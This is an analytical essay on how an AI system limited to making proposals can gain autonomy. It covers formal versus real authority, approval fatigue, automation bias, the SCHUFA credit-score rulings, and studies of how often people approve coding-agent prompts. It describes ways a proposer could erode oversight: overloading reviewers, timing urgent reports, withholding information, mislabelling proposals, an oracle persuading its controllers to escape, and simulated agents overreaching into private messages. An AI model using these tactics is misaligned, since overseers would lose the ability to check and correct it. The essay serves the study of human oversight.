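# How an AI system that can only make proposals could still gain autonomy

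## What a proposal-only system is and what would count as more autonomy

A proposal-only system is an AI system that can recommend actions, such as a repair, a medical treatment or a troop movement, but a person must approve them before they take effect. People use these systems when they want a machine's analysis but do not trust the machine to act alone. Formally, a person makes every decision, but the system may still come to decide a good deal, because it chooses what to propose and usually writes the explanation the person relies on.

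### Why people have wanted systems that only advise

The idea has a long history in discussions of AI risk. Karnofsky (2012) distinguished "tools" from "agents" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that researched the dangers of advanced AI. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the calculation to a user, who decides whether to act on it, as with a route on Google Maps. Karnofsky thought a tool would be far safer because it would have no aim of its own to advance by misleading the user.

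Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that telling a program in English to "just make suggestions" leaves its design open, because someone still has to specify how it picks what to show. He added that the user may be unable to check a suggestion, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a protein that cures cancer. He also admitted that he had thought a fair amount about what a human's approval of a suggestion gains, but had not got far in stating it precisely.

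The idea of limiting an AI system to proposals has recurred in different forms. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and does not pursue goals in it. There are also more mundane reasons to leave decisions to people. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) uses as a source of regulatory criteria, includes a requirement that a human make the final decision. A person who must approve each step also has a chance to stop a mistake. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the scarcity of such chances as a distinctive danger of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps.

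### The parts of the arrangement

For example, a company might run an online shop on a few dozen servers and have an AI assistant read the servers' logs and settings. When the checkout page slows down, the assistant looks for a cause and proposes a change, such as restarting one server. It also writes a short report with the symptoms, the suspected cause and the likely side effects of the change. An engineer reads the report and decides whether to make the change.

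Real products come close to this. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a documentation page for an agent that maintains services on the Azure cloud, gives an example in which the agent finds that high memory use is slowing an app. It proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows the engineer Approve and Deny buttons.

The assistant is the system, the restart is the proposal, and the engineer is the overseer. The supporting report is separate from the proposal, since the same restart could come with a thorough report or a misleading one. The engineer's approval is also separate from the execution, which is the restart itself. The default, meaning what happens if she says no, matters too. Here, the checkout page stays slow and customers leave. Some designs explicitly separate these parts. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026),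 written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. It also requires a justification that the human can trace to the data behind it.

Nobody approves the supporting report, however. The engineer reads it before she reaches the gate between the proposal and its execution, so even in a well-built arrangement the report affects her beliefs without passing any gate. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) raises the same problem for "oracles", AI systems confined to answering questions. It argues that even if the confinement is perfect, the answers still affect the world, and a skilled enough system could plausibly trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. The paper concedes that this risk is hard to model, partly because it is unclear how easily answers manipulate people.

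### The strict case and the looser case

In the strict case, the system lacks write access (the technical ability to change files, settings or the outside world directly), so a person carries out its proposals. The server assistant can read, for example, but the engineer types the restart command herself. In the looser case, the system has write access but must wait for approval before using it.

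One commercial product recently moved from the first case to the second. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to give its operations agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, according to its *Document history* (2026), AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent make changes itself. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature on two staged faults. In one, the agent asked for approval to add a network route and repaired the connection after Takayama approved. In the other, AWS's list of supported operations blocked the change. Each approval creates temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation, and the agent will not delete resources even if the operator approves.

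Those precautions guard against a system running something other than what it described, a problem that hardly arises in the strict case. An engineer who types the command herself at least sees it. This advantage shrinks if she pastes in whatever the assistant wrote, since the strict case then differs from the looser one by only a few keystrokes.

Coding agents mostly belong to the looser case. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, Claude Code researches and proposes changes but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan.

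A product can be proposal-only for some outputs and not for others. In Microsoft's Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarts. The agent can send emails and post to Teams, a workplace chat program, without approval.

### Three kinds of gain

Existing definitions of autonomy mostly concern what designers allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far an agent's designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper's five levels are defined by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently.

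These definitions work well for setting limits, but they miss much of what could go wrong with a proposal-only system. Under the first, the system gains autonomy only when somebody redesigns it. Under the second, a strict proposal-only system has almost no autonomy because it executes nothing, and it could never gain any without write access. Under either definition, the system's autonomy would not increase if an engineer stopped reading its reports.

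Autonomy can be defined more broadly, to take the overseer into account, as the range of outcomes a system settles without an informed human decision, whether it has permission to settle them or does so only in practice. A decision is informed if the overseer actually examined the proposal and had the facts and alternatives she would have needed to decide otherwise. Under this definition, the server assistant can gain autonomy in three ways.

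A proposal-only system can be given wider formal permission. For example, the company might let it restart test servers without asking. Microsoft recommends a version of this in which users start in Review mode, watch for two to four weeks, and switch the patterns "you're always approving" to Autonomous mode.

It can also gain real authority, a term from the economics of organisations for effective control over decisions, regardless of who has the right to make them. The engineer may read every line and still choose between two options that the assistant selected, using measurements that it also selected. She still has formal authority, which is the recognised right to make the decision.

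Scrutiny of each proposal can also weaken. An engineer who spent five minutes reviewing a proposed restart in January might spend ten seconds on the same proposal in June. This is called approval fatigue when it comes from answering many similar requests.

A little arithmetic shows how the three combine. Of all the changes that take effect, let *f* be the share that the assistant makes under a standing permission. Of the rest, let *c* be the share that the engineer really examines. Of those, let *r* be the share in which she has enough information, and enough of a choice, to have caught a bad proposal. The share of changes that nobody settled by an informed decision is then

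A = 1 − (1 − f) × c × r.

Suppose the assistant has no standing permissions (*f* = 0), the engineer examines 60% of proposals, and she has what she needs in 90% of those (*r* = 90%), so A is 46%. If the company then allows the assistant to make 30% of the changes without asking, A rises to 62%. If instead the permissions stay at zero and *r* falls to 50% because the reports have become thinner, A rises to 70%. If only the share of proposals she examines falls, from 60% to 20%, A rises to 82%.

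These numbers are invented, and the formula is crude. It gives a restart the same weight as a change to the payment database, and it leaves out changes the assistant never proposed, which can matter just as much. But it shows that the permission settings, the one thing an auditor can simply look up, may account for the smallest of the three gains.

### Some hard cases

Suppose an engineer approves 98 of an assistant's 100 proposals because 98 of them were good. If she examined them and could have caught a bad one, the assistant has gained no autonomy. An engineer who approves proposals without reading them could have the same approval rate. The two engineers differ in how they would have treated a bad proposal, and no one can learn that from records of good ones.

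The case is harder when the overseer cannot judge the advice at all. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of a player choosing among N doors, one of which hides a prize. An adviser knows which door it is but may be hostile. Picking at random wins with probability 1/N, so the player should follow the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, even an adviser who is 85% likely to be hostile is worth following. The same reasoning applies to a chess player in a nearly hopeless position, and plausibly to an engineer whose shop has been offline for three hours. Deferring may be her best choice, but the assistant then determines the outcome, which counts as a gain in real authority.

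A system can also gain autonomy properly, through a fair trial. Karnofsky suggested that programmers might let a tool skip particular steps of human review, in his case for collecting data, once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. If the company tests the assistant properly and then lets it restart test servers on its own, the assistant has more autonomy by any definition. "Gain" here means a change in who decides what. Whether the change was justified depends on how good the trial was, including whether the assistant had any influence over which cases went into it.

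Sometimes software approves proposals instead of a person. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which a fixed rule blocks, say, a refund above an authority limit. OpenAI lets users of Codex, its coding agent, send eligible approval requests to a second AI agent. Neither arrangement is proposal-only, because no person approves the individual action, and a company that replaces its engineer with either one has given the system more autonomy. More autonomy often comes with more danger, but this change may have made the company's servers safer if the engineer was no longer paying attention.

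### Three causes of the same gain

After six months, the engineer may be approving restarts almost immediately, and the company may be considering dropping the approval step. This could happen in at least three ways.

The assistant might try to gain autonomy, choosing proposals and wording because they lead to wider permission. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately analyse this as a worst case by modelling an oracle that gets its highest possible reward for escaping.

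Or training might select for it. If the developer rewards the assistant whenever engineers approve its proposals, training will strengthen whatever gets approval, which could be better repairs or more confident reports. This can happen even if the system has no goal of gaining autonomy.

Or people may gradually pay less attention. A fixed script that has no goals and doesn't learn could have this effect on an engineer by proposing sensible restarts for six months.

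The approval log might look identical in all three histories, but the remedies differ. Retraining the assistant does not correct drift, and rotating the engineers does not remove a bias from training. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode has since become the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The announcement gave an ordinary motive, that frequent approvals prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. This change is closest to the third cause, drift, except that it was deliberate, and it is not evidence that a model sought more freedom.

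### Carrying results over from other systems

Most of the experiments relevant to these questions tested chatbots, whose users usually have nothing to approve, or agents with write access, which can do things the server assistant cannot. Each result therefore needs an argument for why it should hold for a proposal-only system, and some of these arguments are much better than others. If an agent with write access reports tests that it never ran, the finding applies fairly well, since the server assistant also writes reports that the engineer depends on. The argument is much weaker when an agent edits the file that holds its own permissions, because the server assistant has no way to do this, though the finding might still be evidence of what the model tends to do.

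Studies of advice have a different gap. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes a read-only AI adviser that runs no tools, takes no actions and submits no answers, and the system it advises can ignore it. Even so, the advice can change what that system later does and observes. This is very close to the strict case, except that the recipient is another AI model. A human engineer can ask colleagues, remembers past outages and has limited patience, and any of these could make advice affect her more or less.

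## Formal authority and real authority

The person with the right to make a decision is often not the person who really makes it. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. In the model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates for her and makes suggestions. In the online shop, the engineer is the principal and the AI assistant is the agent. The model is about human employees, but much of it also applies to an AI system that can only make proposals, because it depends mainly on who knows what.

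### How the model works

Suppose the checkout page is slow and there are several possible fixes, such as restarting a server, undoing last night's update or adding memory. At first they all look alike. Each would bring the company some profit and the agent some private benefit. For an employee, this might be less work or a better career. For an AI system, it could be whatever its training rewarded, such as approval. Some fixes are harmful enough that neither party would pick one blindly, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. The model then goes as follows:

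1. The engineer investigates. With probability E she learns what every fix is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing.
2. The assistant investigates too, and learns the same with probability e.
3. If the assistant is informed, it suggests the fix it likes best.
4. If the engineer is informed, she picks the fix she likes best, whatever the assistant suggested. If she is uninformed, she accepts the suggestion, because on average it beats doing nothing.

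Let B be the company's profit from the engineer's favourite fix, and b the assistant's benefit from its own favourite. Two "congruence parameters", α and β, describe how far their interests agree. If the assistant's favourite goes ahead, the company earns αB on average. If the engineer's favourite goes ahead, the assistant gets βb on average. Both parameters are above 0 and at most 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. The expected payoffs, or utilities, of the engineer (P) and the assistant (A) are

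uₚ = EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

uₐ = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e).

In each line, the first term covers the cases where the engineer is informed, and the second covers those where only the assistant is informed. The last term is the burden of investigating, which rises more steeply as the investigator nears certainty.

The assistant has real authority when it is informed and the engineer is not. The engineer is informed with probability E and the assistant with probability e, so this happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose e is 0.9. If the engineer investigates well enough that E is 0.6, the assistant has real authority 36% of the time. If she gets busier and E falls to 0.1, it has real authority 81% of the time, even though she still has to approve every change and its permissions are the same.

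The assistant's private benefit, b, does not appear in (1 − E)e, so the formula applies equally to a system with no goals. The model may understate the problem, because in the model an informed engineer knows the value of every possible fix, including those the assistant left out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

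### What else shifts real authority, and what a proposer can influence

Aghion and Tirole examine several reasons a boss might keep the right to decide and still lose control. One is overload. If the engineer supervises ten assistants, attention to one leaves less for the others, so E falls for all of them. An assistant can add to the overload by splitting one change into twelve proposals or attaching a forty-page report to each.

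Some overload is always optimal in the model, because an overloaded boss cannot interfere much, and an employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. The boss could promise not to interfere, but the employee would not believe her. This benefit of overload mostly disappears with software, which is not discouraged when an engineer overrules it, although training could produce a similar effect. Intervention does not discourage all people either. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, give the example of Apple's designers, who found Steve Jobs's constant interventions motivating. In their model, a boss who examines an employee's idea can spare them both a bad project, so her checking may encourage him.

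Urgency can also limit how much a boss investigates. Aghion and Tirole imagine a product that will soon be obsolete, so each day the boss spends investigating is a day of lost sales. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not investigate at all. A subordinate whose project she would dislike might therefore gain by proposing it late, though the delay could make her suspicious. An AI assistant has similar influence if it decides when to report a fault and how urgent to call it.

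A boss may also build a reputation for overruling people only in important matters. This differs from approving blindly, because she may know of a better option and still approve the proposal. She sets the policy, but an assistant that labels proposals as major or minor can influence which ones she overrules.

The company mostly controls the remaining causes. If it rewards a subordinate for good results, he finds more projects to recommend and his boss has less reason to check them. If several people share the benefits of checking, each may leave the work to the others, although extra reviewers can help when each has time to check only a little. An AI system has some influence over how closely its proposals are checked if it can choose which reviewer to ask.

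A proposer can also make its proposals easier or harder to check by choosing what to tell the boss. Suppose the subordinate knows something that would make her investigation easier. He gets βb on average if she becomes informed and eb if she stays uninformed, so he shares what he knows only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, he keeps quiet unless her favourite project is worth more than 90% as much to him as his own. Unlike the formula for real authority, this result depends on motive. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest that it could apply to AI systems that act strategically, whose incentive to share information might depend on what they believe the human knows. They describe this part of the analysis as speculative.

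### From better information to real authority

The argument that a system can gain real authority simply by becoming better at its job has six steps:

1. The assistant knows more than the engineer about the changes it proposes.
2. Checking a proposal costs the engineer time.
3. The better she expects a proposal to be, the less she gains by checking it.
4. So as the assistant improves, she checks less.
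5. If she has not checked a proposal, she does best to accept it, provided she expects it to beat the default.
6. So as the assistant improves, it settles more outcomes, even if its permissions stay the same.

The assistant plausibly knows more about anything in the servers' logs, but it may not know more about facts outside them, such as a big sale that starts at noon.

The claim that good proposals reduce checking follows from the engineer's utility function. She investigates until a little more investigation costs as much as it gains her, which happens when

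(1 − αe)B = gₚ′(E),

where gₚ′(E) is the cost of raising E slightly. For example, let B be 100, α be 0.8 and the cost of checking be 50E², so that she chooses E = 1 − αe. If e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, E falls from 0.6 to 0.28, and the assistant's real authority rises from 20% to 65%. Had she kept checking as before, it would have risen only to 36%.

However, this version assumes that the two investigate at the same time. An engineer at an approval gate usually starts after the proposal arrives, and Aghion and Tirole note that her checking then no longer depends on e. The condition becomes (1 − α)B = gₚ′(E), so the argument survives in a modified form, in which she checks less only if she expects the proposals to suit her better. Strictly, α measures agreement and not accuracy, but an engineer judging a proposal probably cannot tell an honest mistake from a difference in aims, so fewer mistakes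 or fewer differences would give her less reason to check.

The step from not checking a proposal to accepting it is less secure, because it assumes that the assistant's favourite fix is never worse for the company than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some proposals could do real damage, even an uninformed boss can use her formal authority to refuse approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules the damage out. For instance, the engineer could demand proof that a restart will not lose any orders. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

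### Is accepting good advice a loss?

One might object that the engineer has lost nothing worth having. If the assistant's advice is good, accepting it saves her time and the shop runs better.

Whether this is right depends on α. In the earlier example, E fell from 0.6 to 0.1, with e at 0.9 and B at 100. If α is 1, the company's expected profit before the cost of checking falls only from 96 to 91, and the engineer could easily have better uses for the time. If α is 0.2, expected profit falls from about 67 to 26. The assistant's real authority rises from 36% to 81% in both cases, so knowing how much real authority it has is little help in judging whether the company should worry.

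The model also assumes that the engineer knows α, but in practice she has to guess. Suppose she starts checking only after a proposal arrives, with the same costs as before. If she believes α is 0.8, she will investigate well enough to be informed about one proposal in five. If α is really 0.2, the company nets 34 per proposal after the cost of checking. If she had known α, she would have been informed about four in five, and the company would have netted 52. She may not discover her mistake for a long time, because when she accepts a proposal unchecked, she does not see what the best alternative would have earned.

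So the objection is sound when an overseer has good independent reasons to think the system's aims match hers, but much weaker when her confidence comes from proposals she accepted without checking.

### Why a less reliable AI can be preferable

Some of the problem remains even when the company and the system agree perfectly. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a company that employs both a human and an AI. The AI has no aims of its own. It finds either the best option for the company or nothing, and its reliability is the probability that it finds the best option. The human can also learn what the options are worth, but this takes effort.

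In the version closest to a proposal-only system, the human has the final say. If he has learned the options' values, he picks his own favourite. Otherwise, he accepts the AI's recommendation. His gain from putting a little more effort into learning the values is proportional to 1 − Rβ, where R is the AI's reliability, so he tries less when the AI is more reliable. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling "asleep at the wheel".

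In the worked case, the cost of effort is h²/2 and b is 1, which gives h = 1 − βR. The AI has real authority when it is informed and the human is not, which happens with probability (1 − h)R, or βR². Doubling the AI's reliability therefore quadruples its chance of having real authority. If β is 0.8 and R rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the human's chance of learning the values falls from 68% to 36%, and the AI's chance of having real authority rises from 13% to 51%.

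This can reduce the company's profit. Let α also be 0.8 and B be 100. Without any AI, the company earns 80. An AI with a reliability of 0.2 reduces this to about 70, and one with a reliability of 0.4 reduces it to 67. The better AI is worse for the company because it discourages the human more than it helps. Beyond 0.4, improvements raise profit again, but the company earns less than it would without an AI until reliability passes 0.8. At 0.9, the company earns 87.

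These thresholds should not be taken literally. In the worked case, a human without an AI always finds out what he needs to know, which makes having no AI look better than it should, and the company's profit excludes the value of his time. The model is also not based on data. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a particular concern for systems that are good enough that people stop learning but not yet good enough to work without them. Athey and colleagues also consider an "antagonistic" AI, which a company biases towards options that its employee dislikes so that he works harder to avoid them.

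### When a court treats a score as the decision

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect their boss to refuse. They also suggest looking at how courts assess who was really in control.

In December 2023, the CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, decided such a case, C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

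Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases". The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

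The ruling applies to decisions about people, so it would not cover a server restart. It is still a useful legal counterpart to real authority, because the court looked beyond the formal right to decide. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that the CJEU relied on the German court's findings about how heavily the banks depended on the scores. The CJEU also set no numerical threshold, and a refusal rate cannot show whether the banks followed the scores blindly or examined each application and agreed.

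*From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study, describes workers who had to explain decisions to customers even though an AI system had authority over those decisions.

Later cases have mostly concerned what SCHUFA and similar agencies must explain, and who must prove that a score was decisive. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to reject a customer. The court reaffirmed the SCHUFA ruling even though the phone company could be considered the ultimate decision-maker (NYU, *Explaining Credit Scores*). It also required an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

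German courts then disagreed about proof. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that a company that pays for scores bases its decisions largely on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Two months later, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), OLG Nürnberg, a higher court, held that the mere possibility of influence was not enough proof.

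On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned four judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden, but its reasons partly favoured consumers. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court found six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated and weighed each type of data, and it cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets in general terms.

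The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, explains in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that a new German provision on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026, creates a further exception to the ban on automated decisions. A score that effectively decides a loan can therefore be lawful, but the scoring agency still needs a separate legal basis for processing the person's data.

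## Approvals given with little scrutiny or read too widely

An engineer's approvals, like the banks' refusals in the SCHUFA case, can mean less than they seem to. She may have clicked Approve without looking closely. Or she may have reviewed one change carefully, and the assistant may take her approval to cover other changes she never considered.

### Why scrutiny declines

Approval fatigue develops because checking rarely turns up a problem. If the assistant's first forty restarts were harmless, the engineer has read forty reports without finding anything wrong, and the forty-first looks just like them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to the psychological distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. People mostly use fast judgement for routine decisions and do not easily switch to deliberate reasoning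 in the middle of a task.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first proposal of the morning. An engineer who reads the assistant's diagnosis before forming her own may never think of another cause. People also use poor shortcuts to judge a machine's answers. In studies reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues, users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

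Skill loss develops more slowly than fatigue, and rest does not reverse it. An engineer who once diagnosed outages herself gets less practice when she only reads the assistant's diagnoses, and after a year or two she might not recognise a wrong one even when she is fully alert. A new colleague who has always had the assistant may never learn to recognise one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moments when she has to step in.

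### How often people catch a bad request

The best numbers come from Claude Code, whose users in Manual mode do much the same job as the engineer. They accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure proves that users were careless. Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The AI model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

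The dangerous command was a planted error, a known mistake inserted to test whether a reviewer notices. The result gives a rough value for *c* × *r* in the earlier formula for A, the share of changes made without anyone's informed decision. If people typically catch 13.6% of bad proposals and the system has no standing permissions, A is about 86%. That estimate is probably too high, because the testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that auto mode beats manual approval, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

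The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Fatigue can hardly explain why testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Possible explanations include automation bias, failure to understand the commands, and lack of interest in a practice project.

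Users scrutinise some requests much better than others. When Claude Code presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for permission prompts. They may reject a plan just to ask for changes, so they did not necessarily find something dangerous in 39% of plans. Still, a restart that comes with a written report is more like a plan than a bare shell command, so the engineer may scrutinise it better than the 97% approval rate for permission prompts suggests.

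### Trust or habit

Users also choose how often the agent asks for their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which removes the prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

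Anthropic interprets this as a "steady accumulation of trust" and a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that some users may have wanted fewer prompts all along and taken a while to change the default. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

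The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they might seem, because users may interrupt for reasons other than safety. Once a user has turned off the prompts, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, hanging or excessive (17%).

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Another 31.8% said they stepped back after the agent had worked reliably several times, which seems like earned trust, but 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue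 or too much information. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests were all so similar. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference. Microsoft's advice to automate the patterns "you're always approving" does not distinguish approvals given for these reasons from approvals that reflect a stable preference.

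One way to tell trust from habit is to look at unusual requests. If restarts have gone well, the engineer has a reason to trust the assistant with restarts, but not with deleting a database. If she approves the deletion just as quickly, habit is the more likely explanation. In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Yet Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. The testers may have had too little at stake, or people may overestimate how careful they are, but neither study can settle the question.

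Users often give standing permission instead of approving each action. Anthropic reported that by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

### When more oversight makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions could do harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent. A piece of software called a guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a human reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the probability that she catches a dangerous action is

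q(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, her chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. The results for three capacities were:

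| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

To see why reviewing everything is not the safest policy, consider one more action that the guard could send her. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous. Sending it prevents p × q dangerous actions on average. But it also pushes every later review back by one place, which makes her two points less reliable each time until she reaches the floor. If d dangerous actions are still to come before then, the extra review helps only if

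p × q > 0.02 × d.

If p is 10%, q is 60% and d is 10, the extra review catches 0.06 dangerous actions on average and causes her to miss 0.2 others.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The figures are also high partly because Turan chose hard cases, and the labels for what was dangerous are one person's judgements. In the model, the reviewer never gets to rest and is perfect when fresh, which Anthropic's testers clearly were not. Their catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over at least 50 prompts, a loss of at most about a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. At those rates, the extra review in the example would catch about 0.01 dangerous actions and cause up to about 0.02 misses. So the basic result might hold for real reviewers, even though the numbers in the table would not.

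In a strictly proposal-only system, the engineer has to review everything, the case shown in the last column of the table. The company could ask the assistant for fewer proposals, hire more reviewers, or let the safest changes go ahead without approval. In the model, the last option would make the servers safer but also give the assistant wider formal permission.

The number of harmless proposals matters too. Turan also simulated a single dangerous action hidden among 50 routine ones, with C at 25. When the guard sent 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer, the dangerous one got past her 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, she always caught the dangerous one. An assistant that proposes a lot of minor tidying could tire an engineer in the same way without meaning to.

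### When people set the rules themselves

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide in advance what a system may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach because they went beyond what the user had asked for.

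One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and left the other ten, including all those that overreached, for the participant to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the AI model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

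The people who set rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Approval fatigue does not obviously explain this, because the rule-setters saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average compared with 18. Selection could explain some of the gap, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that people would probably have refused. But it does not explain why the rule-setters blocked less overreach overall, because the 40% they blocked includes those actions. Yan could not identify the cause. One guess is that choosing "ask" felt like a precaution in itself. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked.

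At least some of the 133 approvals were informed decisions rather than mistakes, because the prompts described each action in plain language. All 31 rule-setters who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the offer. The requests for private information are more worrying. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 agreed, although nothing in the day's tasks required it. A "never" rule would have blocked this without blocking anything useful, but participants could not have known that when they set their rules. The day was also simulated, and people might be more careful with their real messages and money.

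### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

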